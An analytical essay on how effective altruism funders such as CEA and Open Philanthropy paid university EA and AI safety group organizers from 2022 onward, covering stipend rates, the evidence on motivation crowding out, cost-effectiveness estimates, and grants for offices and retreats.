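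The statistical evidence is weaker than one might expect from such a famous experiment. The difference between no pay and 1% has a p-value of 0.098, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if the payment made no difference. The p-value is 0.052 for the difference between 1% and 10%, and 0.71 for the difference between no pay and 10%. None of these meets the usual threshold of 0.05. The differences are far from significant when pairs that collected under 100 shekels are excluded, so much of the effect came from pairs who hardly tried. However, the top ten pairs at 1% did collect significantly less than the top ten in the other conditions.

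The experimenters also ran each condition in just two groups of 15 pairs. If one of the six groups happened to be lazier, or had a worse neighbourhood to collect in, the difference could look like an effect of pay. The p-values don't account for this because they treat the pairs as independent.

In a second experiment, with 160 students at the University of Haifa, a very small payment again led to worse results than none. Everyone got 60 shekels for turning up and answered 50 questions from a kind of IQ test. Students who got no further payment averaged 28.4 correct answers, and those who earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer averaged 23.1. Larger payments led to better results than no payment, with averages of 34.7 at one shekel per correct answer and 34.1 at three. Higher pay didn't have that effect in the charity collection, perhaps because the pupils already cared about the cause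 or because 10% still wasn't much money.

Gneezy and Rustichini also tested whether people who set pay anticipate these effects. They offered each of 25 other students a share of what one pair had collected. The student could choose an unpaid pair or a pair on a 1% commission, which would come out of the student's share. Nineteen chose the pair on 1%, although pairs on 1% had collected less on average than unpaid pairs.

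Later work suggests that crowding out depends on how motivated people are to begin with. Dorner and Lancsar (2023), in *Don't pay the highly motivated too much*, predicted that it would be more likely among people who start out highly motivated, and tested this on a varied sample of the general public. The advice in their title is in tension with "pay enough or don't pay at all" when applied to the founders of student groups, who are presumably very motivated.

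These findings probably don't transfer very far to organizers. The pupils collected money on a single day and no pair earned more than 50 shekels, while organizers work for months and could receive thousands of dollars. More importantly, the pupils' pay depended on their results. Gneezy and Rustichini note that in earlier psychological experiments a fixed payment, independent of performance, did not reduce people's motivation. A fixed stipend therefore looks fairly safe, but a grant looks less safe if its renewal depends on how many members change careers, the measure CEA had used to judge its early grants.

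Starting to pay and then stopping could also be worse than never paying. In a 1971 experiment that Gneezy and Rustichini describe, the psychologist Edward Deci paid some college students for solving puzzles and then stopped. In their free time afterwards, those students played with the puzzles less than students who had never been paid.

### "Show us your numbers"

Lewars, who ran another EA organization, had just come back from an EA conference where the main topic of conversation was "some combination of anxiety and scorn about recent spending". In the post, Lewars asked the FTX Future Fund and CEA to publish the rough calculations behind their grants or, if there weren't any, to say so.

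Jessica McCurdy, who worked on CEA's support for university groups, answered the same day. CEA made too many small grants to publish a calculation for each, but McCurdy offered a rule of thumb. McCurdy said firms such as Facebook, McKinsey and Goldman Sachs spend about $1 million a year at each university where they recruit. CEA thought spending at least as much as McKinsey would be worth it over a student's career, though in practice it spent far less. It planned to spend about $1.5 million on university groups in 2022 across about 75 campuses, or about $20,000 per campus.

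McCurdy gave no source for the $1 million. A commenter who was thinking about how to recruit computer scientists for AI safety couldn't find one. Another commenter found that American employers spent an average of $6,110 for each student they hired on campus in 2018, according to the National Association of Colleges and Employers. The University at Buffalo's *How to recruit college students and recent graduates* (2026) gives a similar average of about $6,275. At the 2018 average, $1 million a year would pay for about 164 hires annually from a single university.

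Elite firms surely spend more than average. A commenter named Charles He defended the figure by pointing, without a link, to the staff that these firms list on their recruiting pages for the most prestigious universities. He argued that at over $200,000 per person, plus offices and management, the total would easily pass $1 million. *The Importance of Building EA Communities at Universities*, an undated set of slides promoting campus work, repeats the figure for McKinsey in its opening summary without support.

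The best support for McCurdy's figure comes from Lauren Rivera, a sociologist who interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at top banks, consultancies and law firms and worked on one firm's recruiting team. Kellogg Insight's *A Tilted Playing Field* (2015) reports Rivera's finding that some of these firms had "million-dollar annual recruiting budgets for core schools". This could mean a million dollars per school or for all the core schools together. So the figure is plausible for some firms at a few universities, but McCurdy stated it much too generally.

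Even if it were exactly right, CEA couldn't have worked out from it how much to spend. A firm that recruits badly will eventually notice, because it has to pay the people it hires and can see how they perform. CEA had much less feedback. Rivera also found that the firms' methods were very expensive and didn't necessarily identify the best employees. Lucas Lewit-Mendes, another commenter, asked why CEA was comparing itself with McKinsey when the money could have gone to other EA projects, such as global health charities. The reply was that high corporate spending suggests campus recruiting works, but that one still has to compare the value of a recruit with that of malaria nets.

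Other commenters tried to do the calculation that Lewars had asked for. One supposed that offering someone a $15 dinner makes them 10% more likely to attend, and that attending makes them 1% more likely to have a very impactful career. The commenter valued such a career at 10% of a $100,000 salary for 40 years, or $400,000. The dinner is then worth

0.1 × 0.01 × $400,000 = $400

Lewars thought the percentages were probably orders of magnitude too high. On these assumptions, the dinner breaks even if attending adds about 0.04% to someone's chances, so the commenter's 1% could be up to 25 times too high and the dinner would still be worth buying. If it's 100 times too high, the dinner is worth $4 and the group should stop buying it. Nobody had data to show which case was true.

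Wildeford estimated that telling one more person about EA was worth about $252, so a dinner for ten newcomers could be worth roughly $2,500. A commenter called Fermi–Dirac Distribution replied that this was a maximum, not a sensible price. Someone who values their internet connection at $50,000 a year should still pay the normal rate for it. This is a strong objection to much of funders' reasoning at the time, including CEA's estimate of what a Campus Specialist was worth. If a career change is worth millions, funders have reason to look for the cheapest ways of producing one.

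Lewars had feared that CEA would end up spending about $50 million a year on groups, a figure from its Campus Centre plan. Max Dalton, who led CEA, replied that its whole groups budget for 2022 was $5.4 million and that most of the work at top universities was moving to Open Philanthropy. Lewars conceded that this made the stakes for CEA much lower.

The FTX Future Fund had not replied to Lewars by then, but another commenter quoted an interview in which Bankman-Fried said he was willing to give $100 million to a project without "anything like certainty" that it would succeed. Some commenters shared this attitude and thought Lewars's request would do harm. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours guessed that publishing calculations might cut grantmaking in half, and another argued that funders should worry as much about moving too slowly as about wasting money.

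A commenter called rossaokod asked for better evidence instead of more estimates. After about 13 years, the EA movement had hardly any strong evidence on whether its student groups changed what people did. The commenter suggested taking the 30 or 40 universities where CEA most wanted professional organizers, and providing them to a random half in 2022–23 and to the rest a year later. Comparing the two halves after the first year would have shown roughly what the organizers added, with few drawbacks beyond the delay. Even comparing groups before and after they got a paid organizer was hard, because the movement's survey of its groups had run only three times since 2017 and had changed what it measured. Another commenter, Jonas Vollmer, would have been excited to see such a study, and thought none existed because it's much easier to say that someone else should do one.

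### Recruiting by numbers

The numbers CEA did have were mostly counts of "highly engaged" members. On 12 May, *Bad omens in current community building* (Hawking, 2022) argued that trying to raise this count was driving away some of the people EA most needed. The argument rests on Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. EA's strategists wanted a larger movement that also reasoned well, but by the time that goal reached a second-year university student, it had become an instruction to make more people enthusiastic.

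Hawking described how this looked to a student. Organizers introduced EA from prepared scripts and, without asking, recorded details of private conversations in the kind of database sales teams use. Some had known about EA for only a few months when they were given significant resources and asked to expand a group. A friend of Hawking's raised objections at the first session of an introductory fellowship. The organizers thanked him, didn't really answer, and built the rest of the course on the claims he had disputed.

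Hawking then imagined two newcomers. Alice has met plenty of people with strange, persuasive ideas, so she argues back and reserves judgement. Bob is unsure what to do with his life and finds the arguments, and the prospect of a close group of friends, very appealing. An organizer who has to produce ten highly engaged members will spend the afternoon with Bob. If every group does this, the movement slowly fills with people who are easy to convince, and some of them become the next organizers.

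Hawking considered AI safety a partial exception. One person who works on it is worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who think it sounds fairly important, so it makes sense to look for deep commitment. But Hawking also thought that the best AI safety researchers reason unusually well, so a group that puts off people like Alice could end up with its worst prospects instead of its best.

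The evidence for these objections was a handful of acquaintances and two invented characters. One commenter pointed out that you could just as easily invent a sceptic who loves EA and a lost soul who joins another club. Another, who had organized in Cambridge for a long time, had overheard about ten groups of three students calling EA a cult after visiting its table at a freshers' fair. These students were at most 1.5% of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who had walked past, but others may have shared their view, since most people presumably don't voice their opinions within earshot of the organizers.

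Hawking said little about stipends but offered a rule that applies to them. Under it, a group can offer free pizza for attending a discussion, but shouldn't make things people want, such as respect or a group of friends, conditional on professing the right beliefs. A stipend for running an AI safety group could follow or break this rule, depending on whether an organizer who came to doubt the case for AI safety could say so and keep the money.

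The problem Hawking described is also very hard to measure, because people who leave a student group rarely explain why. One of the post's suggestions was to offer them pizza in exchange for feedback.

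## August 2022: Open Philanthropy's stipends for student organizers

Less than four months after Rosenfeld's post, Open Philanthropy announced that it expected to pay student organizers somewhat more than they had been getting. It had launched the University Organizer Fellowship in mid-2022, partly to replace CEA's funding for organizers. In early August, Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel, who both worked on the programme, explained their reasoning on the EA movement's forum and spent three days answering questions. They discussed EA groups and AI safety groups together, and most of their evidence came from EA groups.

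### How the scheme worked

Students and non-students could both apply, and the group could be at almost any university. CEA had kept its best-paid roles for a short list of prestigious institutions, but Bergal wanted applications from everywhere except a few places where making grants was too difficult or too sensitive. When a first-year student in Singapore asked whether a footnote on the programme's page excluded Singapore, Bergal replied that the footnote was left over from an older version and deleted it. Applicants didn't need organizing experience or a particular university in mind.

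Bergal said that anyone who spent more than five hours a semester organizing should strongly consider applying, though Open Philanthropy later set a minimum of ten hours a semester. Most grants were for 15 hours a week or less. A group could have any number of paid organizers. People planning to work at least ten hours a week applied for themselves, and a group's leader could request money for everyone else.

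Open Philanthropy calculated each stipend from the applicant's estimate of their weekly hours, adjusting for factors such as the local cost of living, the role and the person's experience. Organizers could spend up to 10% of their paid time learning about their group's subject, though introductory reading didn't count. An AI safety organizer might read research papers on interpretability, the attempt to work out what is going on inside an AI model. Open Philanthropy would not pay for work already done.

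Open Philanthropy gave the organizers grants rather than employing them, and did not explain why. One likely reason is that it didn't want to manage them. CEA had just found that hiring and supervising organizers took a lot of work, and Bergal said the new programme would offer no mentoring or retreats, at least at first. Employing students in dozens of countries would also have meant dealing with each country's employment law. Student visas often restrict paid work too, which may be why Open Philanthropy later asked applicants whether they were in the United States on a visa.

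A grant gives an organizer more freedom than a job does, but less protection. Nobody directs the work from week to week or pays overtime if a retreat takes twice as long to plan as expected. The funder also takes a risk, since a student who loses interest in October may already have the whole year's money. Organizers have to deal with the tax on the grant themselves. At first, full-time organizers in the US got an extra $14,050 a year for health insurance, including $4,050 to cover the tax on that extra payment.

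Groups could request money for expenses on the same form, with or without a stipend. Open Philanthropy said these awards commonly ranged from $2,000 to $40,000 a year. It aimed to answer within six weeks, and groups that needed money sooner could ask CEA, which still had a fund for urgent expenses.

### Why fund AI safety groups as well as EA groups?

CEA had mainly paid people to run EA groups. Bergal wanted to try a much wider range of groups, and gave the new Harvard AI Safety Team as an example of a group Open Philanthropy was excited about. Very few groups like it existed, so funding some would be a good way to learn whether they worked.

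Zabel's main argument was that the way people had come to longtermist work shaped how they recruited others. Most had become interested through EA's philosophy, so they found that route compelling and were good at explaining it. Zabel doubted that many of them would have tried to recruit AI safety researchers by teaching students a general philosophy of doing good, and hoping some would follow a long chain of reasoning to AI, if they had learned of the case for worrying about AI without ever hearing of EA. Zabel thought they would more likely have gone straight to people in relevant fields and talked about AI.

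On this view, most students don't need the philosophy. They already think human extinction would be terrible, and if it might well happen within a hundred years, trying to prevent it is obviously worthwhile, "no fancy philosophy needed". Zabel's evidence was the huge number of fantasy and science fiction stories about people trying to save the world. These stories do suggest that people care about extinction, but an AI safety group also has to persuade students that AI could cause it, which is probably harder.

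Zabel thought a better analogy was global health and farm animal welfare, which EA had been involved in but which had always attracted many valuable people who weren't committed to EA. AI safety could do the same. Zabel also thought groups were strongest when their organizers knew and cared a lot about the subject. Some potential organizers would be much keener to run an AI safety group than an EA group.

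Zabel also thought that paying organizers well would make much more sense to outsiders in an AI safety group than in an EA group. People associate EA with cost-effectiveness and helping the global poor, so a generous stipend in an EA group can make them ask why the money isn't being spent on malaria nets. They associate AI safety with the tech industry, where pay is high, and an AI safety group doesn't imply that it is the best possible use of money.

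This seems right about the charge of hypocrisy, but I doubt it would be a complete answer for many students.

Students are at least as likely to compare an AI safety group with other campus clubs, whose organizers work for free, as with Google. They may also wonder why a rich donor wants to pay their classmates to talk to them about AI. Open Philanthropy ended undergraduate stipends at the end of 2024, including those for AI safety groups.

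### What it paid

At first Open Philanthropy quoted annual rates for full-time work and scaled them down for part-time organizers. In August 2022 one commenter asked what "full-time equivalent" meant for undergraduates, most of whom could not organize for 40 hours a week. Bergal agreed that they couldn't and promised to make the page clearer.

Open Philanthropy gave these early ranges as starting points:

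- $45,000 to $80,000 a year for undergraduates in the US, and $60,000 to $95,000 for everyone else there;
- £31,800 to £47,800 for undergraduates in the UK, and £35,800 to £55,900 for everyone else there.

The page is undated, but its pro-rated pay fits the arrangement people were asking about in August 2022. Open Philanthropy later switched to hourly rates for part-time organizers, and a commenter quoted those rates as current in December 2024. The table compares the two, converting the early ranges to hourly rates by assuming a 2,000-hour full-time year.

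| Part-time organizers | Early rate per hour | Rate per hour by December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US undergraduates | $22.50–$40 | $21–$27 |
| Others in the US | $30–$47.50 | $25–$32 |
| UK undergraduates | £15.90–£23.90 | £15–£19 |
| Others in the UK | £17.90–£27.95 | £18–£23 |

The top US rates fell by about a third. The bottom rate for US undergraduates hardly changed.

Full-time pay moved in the opposite direction, at least at the bottom of the range. By the time Open Philanthropy quoted hourly rates, it offered full-time organizers a baseline of $5,500 to $7,000 a month in the US, or $66,000 to $84,000 a year. The UK baseline was £4,000 to £5,000 a month, or £48,000 to £60,000 a year. Organizers whose work needed technical expertise, such as in AI, could get up to 25% more, which raises the top of the US range to $105,000 before any adjustment for experience. The health insurance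 payment fell to $10,000.

Very few students could have earned close to the annual figures. The $80,000 figure reported in the press in 2023 was a full-time rate. An undergraduate who organized for ten hours a week over a 30-week academic year would have received $6,750 to $12,000 at the early rates, and $6,300 to $8,100 at the later ones. Even 15 hours a week at the top early rate would have paid only $18,000.

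A few people got much more through the Century Fellowship, which Open Philanthropy launched at about the same time for people early in their careers. According to Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship*, fellows received at least $100,000 a year for two years, plus $10,000 a year for personal development. Those who supported student groups automatically got another $100,000 a year for the groups' expenses. Fellows had to work full-time, which ruled out nearly all undergraduates.

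The first cohort had eight members, according to Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort*, and cost about $1.9 million over the two years. At least three of them, including Kuhan Jeyapragasan, had run EA groups, at Stanford, Oxford and Columbia, and all three had moved on to AI safety outreach of some kind. Open Philanthropy closed the fellowship to applications in September 2023, after concluding that shorter grants, or grants for specific activities, almost always made more sense.

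### Is $35 an hour better than $20?

Zabel's basic reason for paying organizers was that the job is hard. Organizers have to learn difficult subjects well enough to discuss them with very bright people, mentor and manage other students, run large events and sort out personal conflicts. They do this at a young age, usually alongside a degree and without a full-time manager. The best of them could easily find something more prestigious or secure.

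Bergal told students to apply even if they would have done the same work as volunteers. Bergal's reasons were that funding generally led people to do better work, and that paid organizers showed other students that the work was valued and didn't require huge sacrifices. Bergal gave no evidence for the first claim, and the experiments on crowding out suggest it isn't always true. However, they give less reason to worry about a fixed stipend than about payment by results.

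The Singaporean student, who had years of experience running student campaigns, thought money mattered for a different reason. The student said many competent organizers would happily work very long hours for a cause but eventually took the first part-time job they could get, even if they were overqualified for it. Another commenter pointed out that an 18-year-old who had just taken over a group might feel presumptuous asking for money, especially if they needed it.

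To show that groups mattered, Zabel cited research on people working on Open Philanthropy's highest-priority projects. These people gave EA groups 6% to 7% of the total credit they assigned to EA and related sources for putting them on their current paths. Student groups received two-thirds to three-quarters of that share, or about 4% to 5% of the total.

The research was probably the 2020 survey of 217 people, in which Rose reports that university groups got 64% to 76% of the credit given to groups. If so, 6% to 7% is a relatively large share. The survey asked about 34 influences, so an equal share would have been about 3%, and Rose found that none got more than 10% of the points. But the total covers only influences connected with EA. When respondents could name anything that had shaped them, about half of their answers had no clear connection with EA.

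A funder can't use the credit that groups received in the past to predict what a higher hourly rate would achieve. Zabel instead considered a hypothetical case in which paying an organizer $35 an hour rather than $20 makes the group five percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of median quality. Zabel was "pretty confident" that the raise would then be cost-effective, setting aside other risks, and noted that a median group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one.

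Zabel didn't say what the raise would cost in total. If the organizer works 300 hours a year, it costs

$15 × 300 = $4,500 a year

A funder who gives this raise in 20 groups spends $90,000 and, on average, gets one extra very strong group for a year.

The answer changes a lot with the size of the effect and the number of organizers in each group who get the raise. This table gives the cost of one extra very strong group for a year:

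| Organizers per group | Chance rises by 1 point | By 5 points | By 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $450,000 | $90,000 | $45,000 |
| 3 | $1,350,000 | $270,000 | $135,000 |
| 6 | $2,700,000 | $540,000 | $270,000 |

Whether $90,000 is a good price depends on what the group produces. If a very strong group has ten strong members and a median group has four, the funder pays $15,000 for each extra strong member. CEA's figures from the year before implied that one extra highly engaged alumnus was worth about $8 million. If a strong member were worth that much, the $4,500 raise would pay for itself by increasing the group's chance of being very strong rather than median by a hundredth of a percentage point.

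Open Philanthropy may have used much lower values than CEA did, but it didn't publish them. Zabel said the internal estimates were rough and hard to follow, and contained sensitive information about how valuable Open Philanthropy thought different kinds of work were and how it expected to divide its money between causes. These are understandable reasons for keeping the estimates private. But Lewars had asked other funders for such estimates in April, and without them nobody outside Open Philanthropy could check whether $35 was a sensible rate.

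For the raise to be worth it, several other things have to be true as well.

- **Pay has to cause the improvement.** Zabel's evidence was that groups varied a lot in how many promising people credited them, even among top universities, which suggested that moderately better organizers could make a big difference. But the most successful groups in the 2020 survey were also among the oldest. And even if better organizers explain the whole gap, higher pay might not attract them. Here Open Philanthropy had only anecdotes, though it had heard a lot of them, about promising people whom low pay had put off.
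- **The extra members have to be a real gain.** Some would have ended up working on AI safety anyway, and the organizer might have done something equally useful with the time.
- **There can't be a better use for the $4,500.** At $20 an hour, it would buy another 225 hours of organizing. A second organizer might well improve a group more than a better-paid first one.
- **Higher pay can't do much harm.** Zabel explicitly set the other risks aside in this example, but they include most of what critics had been worrying about since April. If the raise also makes a group five points more likely to be a bad one that drives people away, the benefit could disappear.

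So the argument is a reason to try higher pay, because the potential benefit is large and the cost is small, but it isn't evidence that higher pay works. Zabel more or less accepted this, saying that Open Philanthropy wasn't sure it would achieve such an effect but thought it was "an experiment worth trying for a few years". Neither Zabel nor Bergal suggested paying similar organizers different rates or comparing paid groups with unpaid ones, so it was not the kind of experiment that rossaokod had proposed in April.

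The later rates for US undergraduates, $21 to $27 an hour, ended up closer to the $20 in Zabel's example than to the $35.

### Choosing the organizers

Bergal looked for four things above all:

- being truth-seeking and open-minded;
- understanding the group's subject well, or at least knowing where one's understanding runs out;
- having enough social skill not to put people off;
- genuinely caring about the group.

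Bergal added the last of these criteria after a commenter pointed out that the original list seemed to describe nice, hardworking philosophers who might not care about the group's aims at all. Bergal agreed, and said the main way to fail this test would be to organize just for the money, which Open Philanthropy should try hard to select against.

Bergal considered ambition and friendliness desirable but not essential. Bergal thought an ambitious organizer with a poor understanding of the subject could be riskier than an unambitious one, because they would misrepresent the ideas to more people. When a commenter asked whether existing organizers should become more ambitious or more truth-seeking, Bergal strongly favored truth-seeking. Bergal also advised groups to focus less on attracting more people and more on building a small core of members who had good discussions.

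This was close to what Hawking had asked for in May. A group following Bergal's advice would have time for Alice, the newcomer who argues back. But in her pay example, Zabel still judged a group by how many strong members it had, and an organizer who knows that will be tempted to count Bob as one.

Bergal relaxed the standards in three cases. The first two were an organizer whom colleagues had met and wanted on the team, and one who did mainly behind-the-scenes work, such as booking rooms. The third was a group far from any other EA activity, where a better organizer was unlikely to come along soon and a weaker one would have less effect on the wider movement.

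By early August 2022, Open Philanthropy had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly, or 60%. It didn't say how many of them ran AI safety groups. Bergal said that most applicants so far had met the funder's high standards. This could easily be true despite the seemingly high success rate, since the students who heard about the programme in its first few months were probably already well connected in the movement.

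It's hard to tell from a form and an interview whether a 19-year-old is truth-seeking. Bergal said the evaluators generally consulted references or advisers, such as Open Philanthropy's other staff and close collaborators, and often relied heavily on their assessments. Someone who has watched a student lead discussions for a year is probably a better judge than a stranger. But the practice favours students who know people the evaluators trust, and an organizer who fell out with one of those people could reasonably worry about getting another grant.

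### What Open Philanthropy thought could go wrong

Zabel acknowledged several of the objections from the spring. The first was that higher pay would attract people who didn't share Open Philanthropy's goals. Zabel had no objection in principle to a mercenary organizer who did the job well, because "we're funding work, not feelings". But it is difficult to measure what an organizer achieves, and Open Philanthropy had limited time to check. An organizer who cares about the goals is less likely to leave suddenly for a better offer, or to start quietly using the group for something else.

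Zabel hoped more staff would help Open Philanthropy avoid funding organizers who were pretending to share its goals. This addresses selection, but Zabel did not discuss the other three mechanisms (motivated reasoning, signalling and dependence) in the post. More staff wouldn't help with a student who started out sincere and then stopped questioning the arguments because they had a stipend.

Zabel preferred to explain unusual decisions in public rather than avoid good ones for fear of disapproval. Zabel thought this had been fairly effective so far, "especially among the people whose opinions seem especially important for our goals". Those people had presumably heard the explanation, but a first-year student who learns from a friend that the AI safety organizers get paid probably won't read a long forum post about it, so the organizer has to explain.

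Zabel also expected Open Philanthropy to make mistakes because it was new to this, and some could be serious. It had assigned fewer staff to student groups than CEA had, so important projects might have to wait for decisions or advice. Zabel admitted to having no great answer to this, but was confident in the team and hoped other organizations would provide the help that Open Philanthropy didn't. CEA planned to keep supporting new university groups through its accelerator programme, which had worked with 32 of them in the previous six months.

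Bergal added a section headed "We could be wrong", which described two opposite mistakes Open Philanthropy might be making. It might be too strict. If the people put off by weak organizers would get involved later anyway, those organizers might do little lasting harm, and Open Philanthropy should fund many more of them. Or it might be too lenient, if weak organizers were driving away the most promising people and damaging the trust that helped the movement work together.

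Finding out which would be difficult, since surveys like the 2020 one largely miss the people a group puts off, as Rose had acknowledged.

### How far the money went

By April 2024, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $5.87 million for the programme's fellows. Its list of places where it had supported groups has 122 entries, but seven are city groups and several universities appear twice, which leaves a little over 100 universities. They include Oxford, Harvard and Stanford, as well as Lupane State University in Zimbabwe, Hanoi University of Science and Technology and the University of Tromsø in northern Norway.

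The list covers EA groups, AI safety groups and others, and usually gives only the university's name. The only AI safety group it identifies is AI Safety Groningen, in the Netherlands, so readers can't work out from the list how much of the $5.87 million went to AI safety.

The average was about $50,000 per place over nearly two years, though the amounts surely varied a lot. The programme spent roughly $3 million a year in total, about what CEA had said in 2021 it would give a single Campus Specialist who had a good use for the money. The eight Century Fellows of 2022 cost about a third as much as all the organizers at these universities combined.

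## From 2022: offices, retreats and event budgets

When The Washington Post mentioned in July 2023 that a student group could get up to $100,000 a year for expenses, Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy replied in a comment on *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (Lizka, 2023). Nearly all the groups it funded had much lower budgets, Gertler wrote, and one American organizer's figures were a good example of a typical one:

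| Item | Approximate cost per year |
| --- | --- |
| Food at events | $2,800 |
| Books and other reading material | $1,500 |
| Digital services, such as Zoom | $200 |
| Annual retreat | $3,000 |
| Total | $7,500 |

Over a 30-week academic year, the food money comes to about $93 a week, enough for six $15 dinners. The retreat is the biggest item, at more than twice the combined total of Harvard's two median club grants for 2022–23.

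Gertler didn't say whether this was an EA group or an AI safety group, and a funder responding to a newspaper article has an obvious reason to pick a modest example. But the total falls within the range Open Philanthropy later gave for typical requests. A larger grant for group expenses, though still at most about half of $100,000, went to the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative, in the UK, in December 2023. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* gives the amount as both $50,006 and £24,551 (about $31,263), perhaps because the foundation changed only one figure when it updated the grant in 2025.

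The best-funded AI safety groups could spend far more than $100,000 because the charities that supported them received separate grants. Some of that money paid for offices.

### Offices at Harvard and MIT

The Harvard AI Safety Team opened an office in autumn 2022, and MIT AI Alignment planned to open one the following February. Open Philanthropy gave CEA money to rent and refurbish the Harvard team's first office, a temporary space, for one year. Later grants went to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a non-profit that has supported both groups since late 2022. CBAI presumably signed the later leases, since it received the money for them.

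Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions and Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* show six grants specifically for the two groups:

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Listed by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not given, probably 2022 | $250,000 | Harvard's temporary office | Open Philanthropy |
| Not given, after February 2023 | $151,678 | Lease of an office for the Harvard group | Open Philanthropy |
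| Not given | $143,751 | Rent of an office for the MIT group | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | $550,000 | Harvard group's activities | Good Ventures |
| December 2023 | $612,470 | MIT group's operating costs and office | Good Ventures |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs of both groups | Good Ventures |

These add up to almost $2.9 million, about half of what Open Philanthropy had recommended for the whole University Organizer Fellowship by April 2024. CBAI also received $387,741 for AI safety outreach and education, which Open Philanthropy said included support for the Harvard and MIT groups.

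Only the first three grants, worth about $545,000, were purely for premises. The funders' descriptions don't give the rents or the intended length of the second and third grants, so it isn't possible to work out what either office cost per year. The later grants give a better idea of the groups' total costs. The $1,170,000 granted in October 2024 is almost exactly the sum of the two grants from about a year earlier, which suggests that each group was spending a little under $600,000 a year, nearly 80 times Gertler's typical budget.

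Both groups kept their offices for years. In 2025 the Harvard group, now called AISST, was still inviting students to an office in Harvard Square for its *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*. In early 2026 the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative was looking for a part-time operations associate to help support the two groups, including by running an office day to day. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) still had its office in autumn 2026, and it names Coefficient Giving as its funder.

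### The Harvard Square office that didn't open

A much more expensive office was planned for Harvard Square, mainly for professionals. *Do you want to work in the new Boston EA office* (Kaleem and Michel, 2022), written by the project's managers, described a space for about 40 people working full-time, with a separate area for student outreach, perhaps on another floor. Students from Harvard and nearby universities could work and hold events there, alongside full-time outreach staff. This was similar to the Campus Centres that CEA had been planning.

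The managers' argument was mostly about location. The site was less than five minutes' walk from most of Harvard's undergraduate residences and 15 minutes from MIT by subway. They also argued that a very good office would attract impressive people from the EA movement, and that students would meet them there.

In August 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $8,875,000 to CEA for a five-year lease and refurbishment. With room for about 50 people, that is

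$8,875,000 ÷ (50 × 5) = $35,500 per person per year

The same money would have funded almost 1,200 groups for a year at Gertler's typical budget. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA* describes a second grant, of $7,644,020 in April 2023, as support for leasing and refurbishing the same office. Open Philanthropy explained that both grants went to one organization, which had changed its name between them. It didn't say whether the second grant replaced the first or added to it, so the total could be anywhere from about $7.6 million to $16.5 million.

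The office was supposed to open in the first half of 2023. When a commenter asked for news in June 2024, one of the managers replied that it "didn't pan out, unfortunately", without explaining why or saying how much of the money had been spent.

In 2025 Kairos considered something similar, a 24-room office in Harvard Square with 36 desks, ten phone booths and a climbing gym downstairs. Topaz and Covarrubias (2025), in *Interested in working from a new Boston AI Safety Hub?*, asked who would use it. They mainly wanted professionals but expected to host some students. This time organizations would pay for the space, with more flexible rates for academics and people on limited budgets, and Kairos would sign a lease only if enough people were interested.

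### Sharing an office in Britain

Student groups in Britain have tended to use shared offices. Two grants totalling £23,575 (about $30,520) paid the Oxford AI Safety Initiative's access fees for one, according to Good Ventures. Longterm Wiki's *Oxford AI Safety Initiative*, which compiles grant records, dates this support to January 2025. The grants were less than an eighth of what Open Philanthropy paid for one year of Harvard's temporary office, though they may have covered a different length of time, and Oxford had no refurbishment to pay for.

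The Cambridge AI Safety Hub shares a building with an organization called Meridian, and in *Join Cambridge AI Safety Hub's Leadership* (2025) it described itself as "housed under Meridian". Good Ventures' *Meridian* records a three-year grant of £717,807, or about £239,000 a year, made in September 2024. The grant pays for the office, events, fellowships, retreats and salaries, and there is no published figure for the rent. Open Philanthropy also listed £164,884 for the hub's events, retreats and staff. That may be an earlier version of the Meridian grant, whose amount changed in December 2024, so adding the two together could count the same money twice.

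Several other offices in the same funders' lists were not for student groups. Open Philanthropy recommended £640,000 over two years for the London Initiative for Safe AI, a workspace for researchers and other professionals. In Berkeley, FAR Labs received $280,000 to run an office for people working on AI safety, according to Good Ventures. It is unclear whether the student groups at Berkeley or Stanford ever had their own offices.

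### What an office adds

The Harvard organizers were very happy with their office. They encouraged members to work and socialize there by default, and believed this led to many more conversations, including with students in the introductory programme. The group held almost all its meetings there, which made them easier to run and feel more professional.

The MIT group, meanwhile, was meeting in classrooms all over campus and losing more of its participants. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* lists the lack of an office as one possible reason. The organizers also suggested three others: MIT's programmes had started later, fewer groups of friends had joined together, and MIT students might just dislike reading groups. Both groups ran the same kind of reading group that semester and only Harvard's had an office, but comparing two universities over one semester can't separate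 the effect of the office from the other explanations.

A classroom is free, so the value of an office depends on how much better it is than a classroom. Rent is due even in summer, when most students are away, and somebody has to manage the space. An office also makes it harder for a funder to withdraw, because ending the rent payments disrupts all of the group's activities, whereas cutting the food budget only affects its dinners.

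An office may also lead the most committed members to stop spending time with everyone else. MIT AI Alignment's executive board decides case by case who can become a member and use the office freely, after an application that takes about an hour. Newcomers do come to the office for the weekly reading group, but people who spend their evenings there will mostly talk to others who already take AI risk seriously. This probably helps research projects but makes members less likely to hear objections. I suspect an office helps a group keep its members more than it helps it find new ones.

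### What happens on a retreat

A retreat takes a group away for a weekend, usually with at least one overnight stay. *University Groups Should Do More Retreats* (tlevin, April 2022) argued that retreats should be a top priority for university EA groups, and maybe the top one. Students are used to discussing ideas in classrooms without acting on them. On a retreat they have time to ask what the ideas mean for their own lives, among people who have already changed their plans.

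The post, by an organizer in Harvard's EA group, gives the rough schedule of that group's spring retreat. People arrived on Friday evening and played board games. On Saturday they went hiking, took one-on-one walks and chose between workshops on AI policy, forecasting and other subjects. That evening they discussed their most important problems in small groups, then had a hot tub and a fire pit. Sunday ended with a session on careers. About 32 people came, and planning took only 10 to 12 hours because the organizers had workshops ready and the retreat centre provided meals. A policy retreat in Washington had taken about 35 hours to plan.

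tlevin guessed that 5% to 10% of attendees might make a major change in their priorities. A commenter asked whether a series of walks around campus would achieve most of this with less work. tlevin thought not, even per hour of organizers' time, because a walk doesn't put people in "a self-contained social world" for a weekend.

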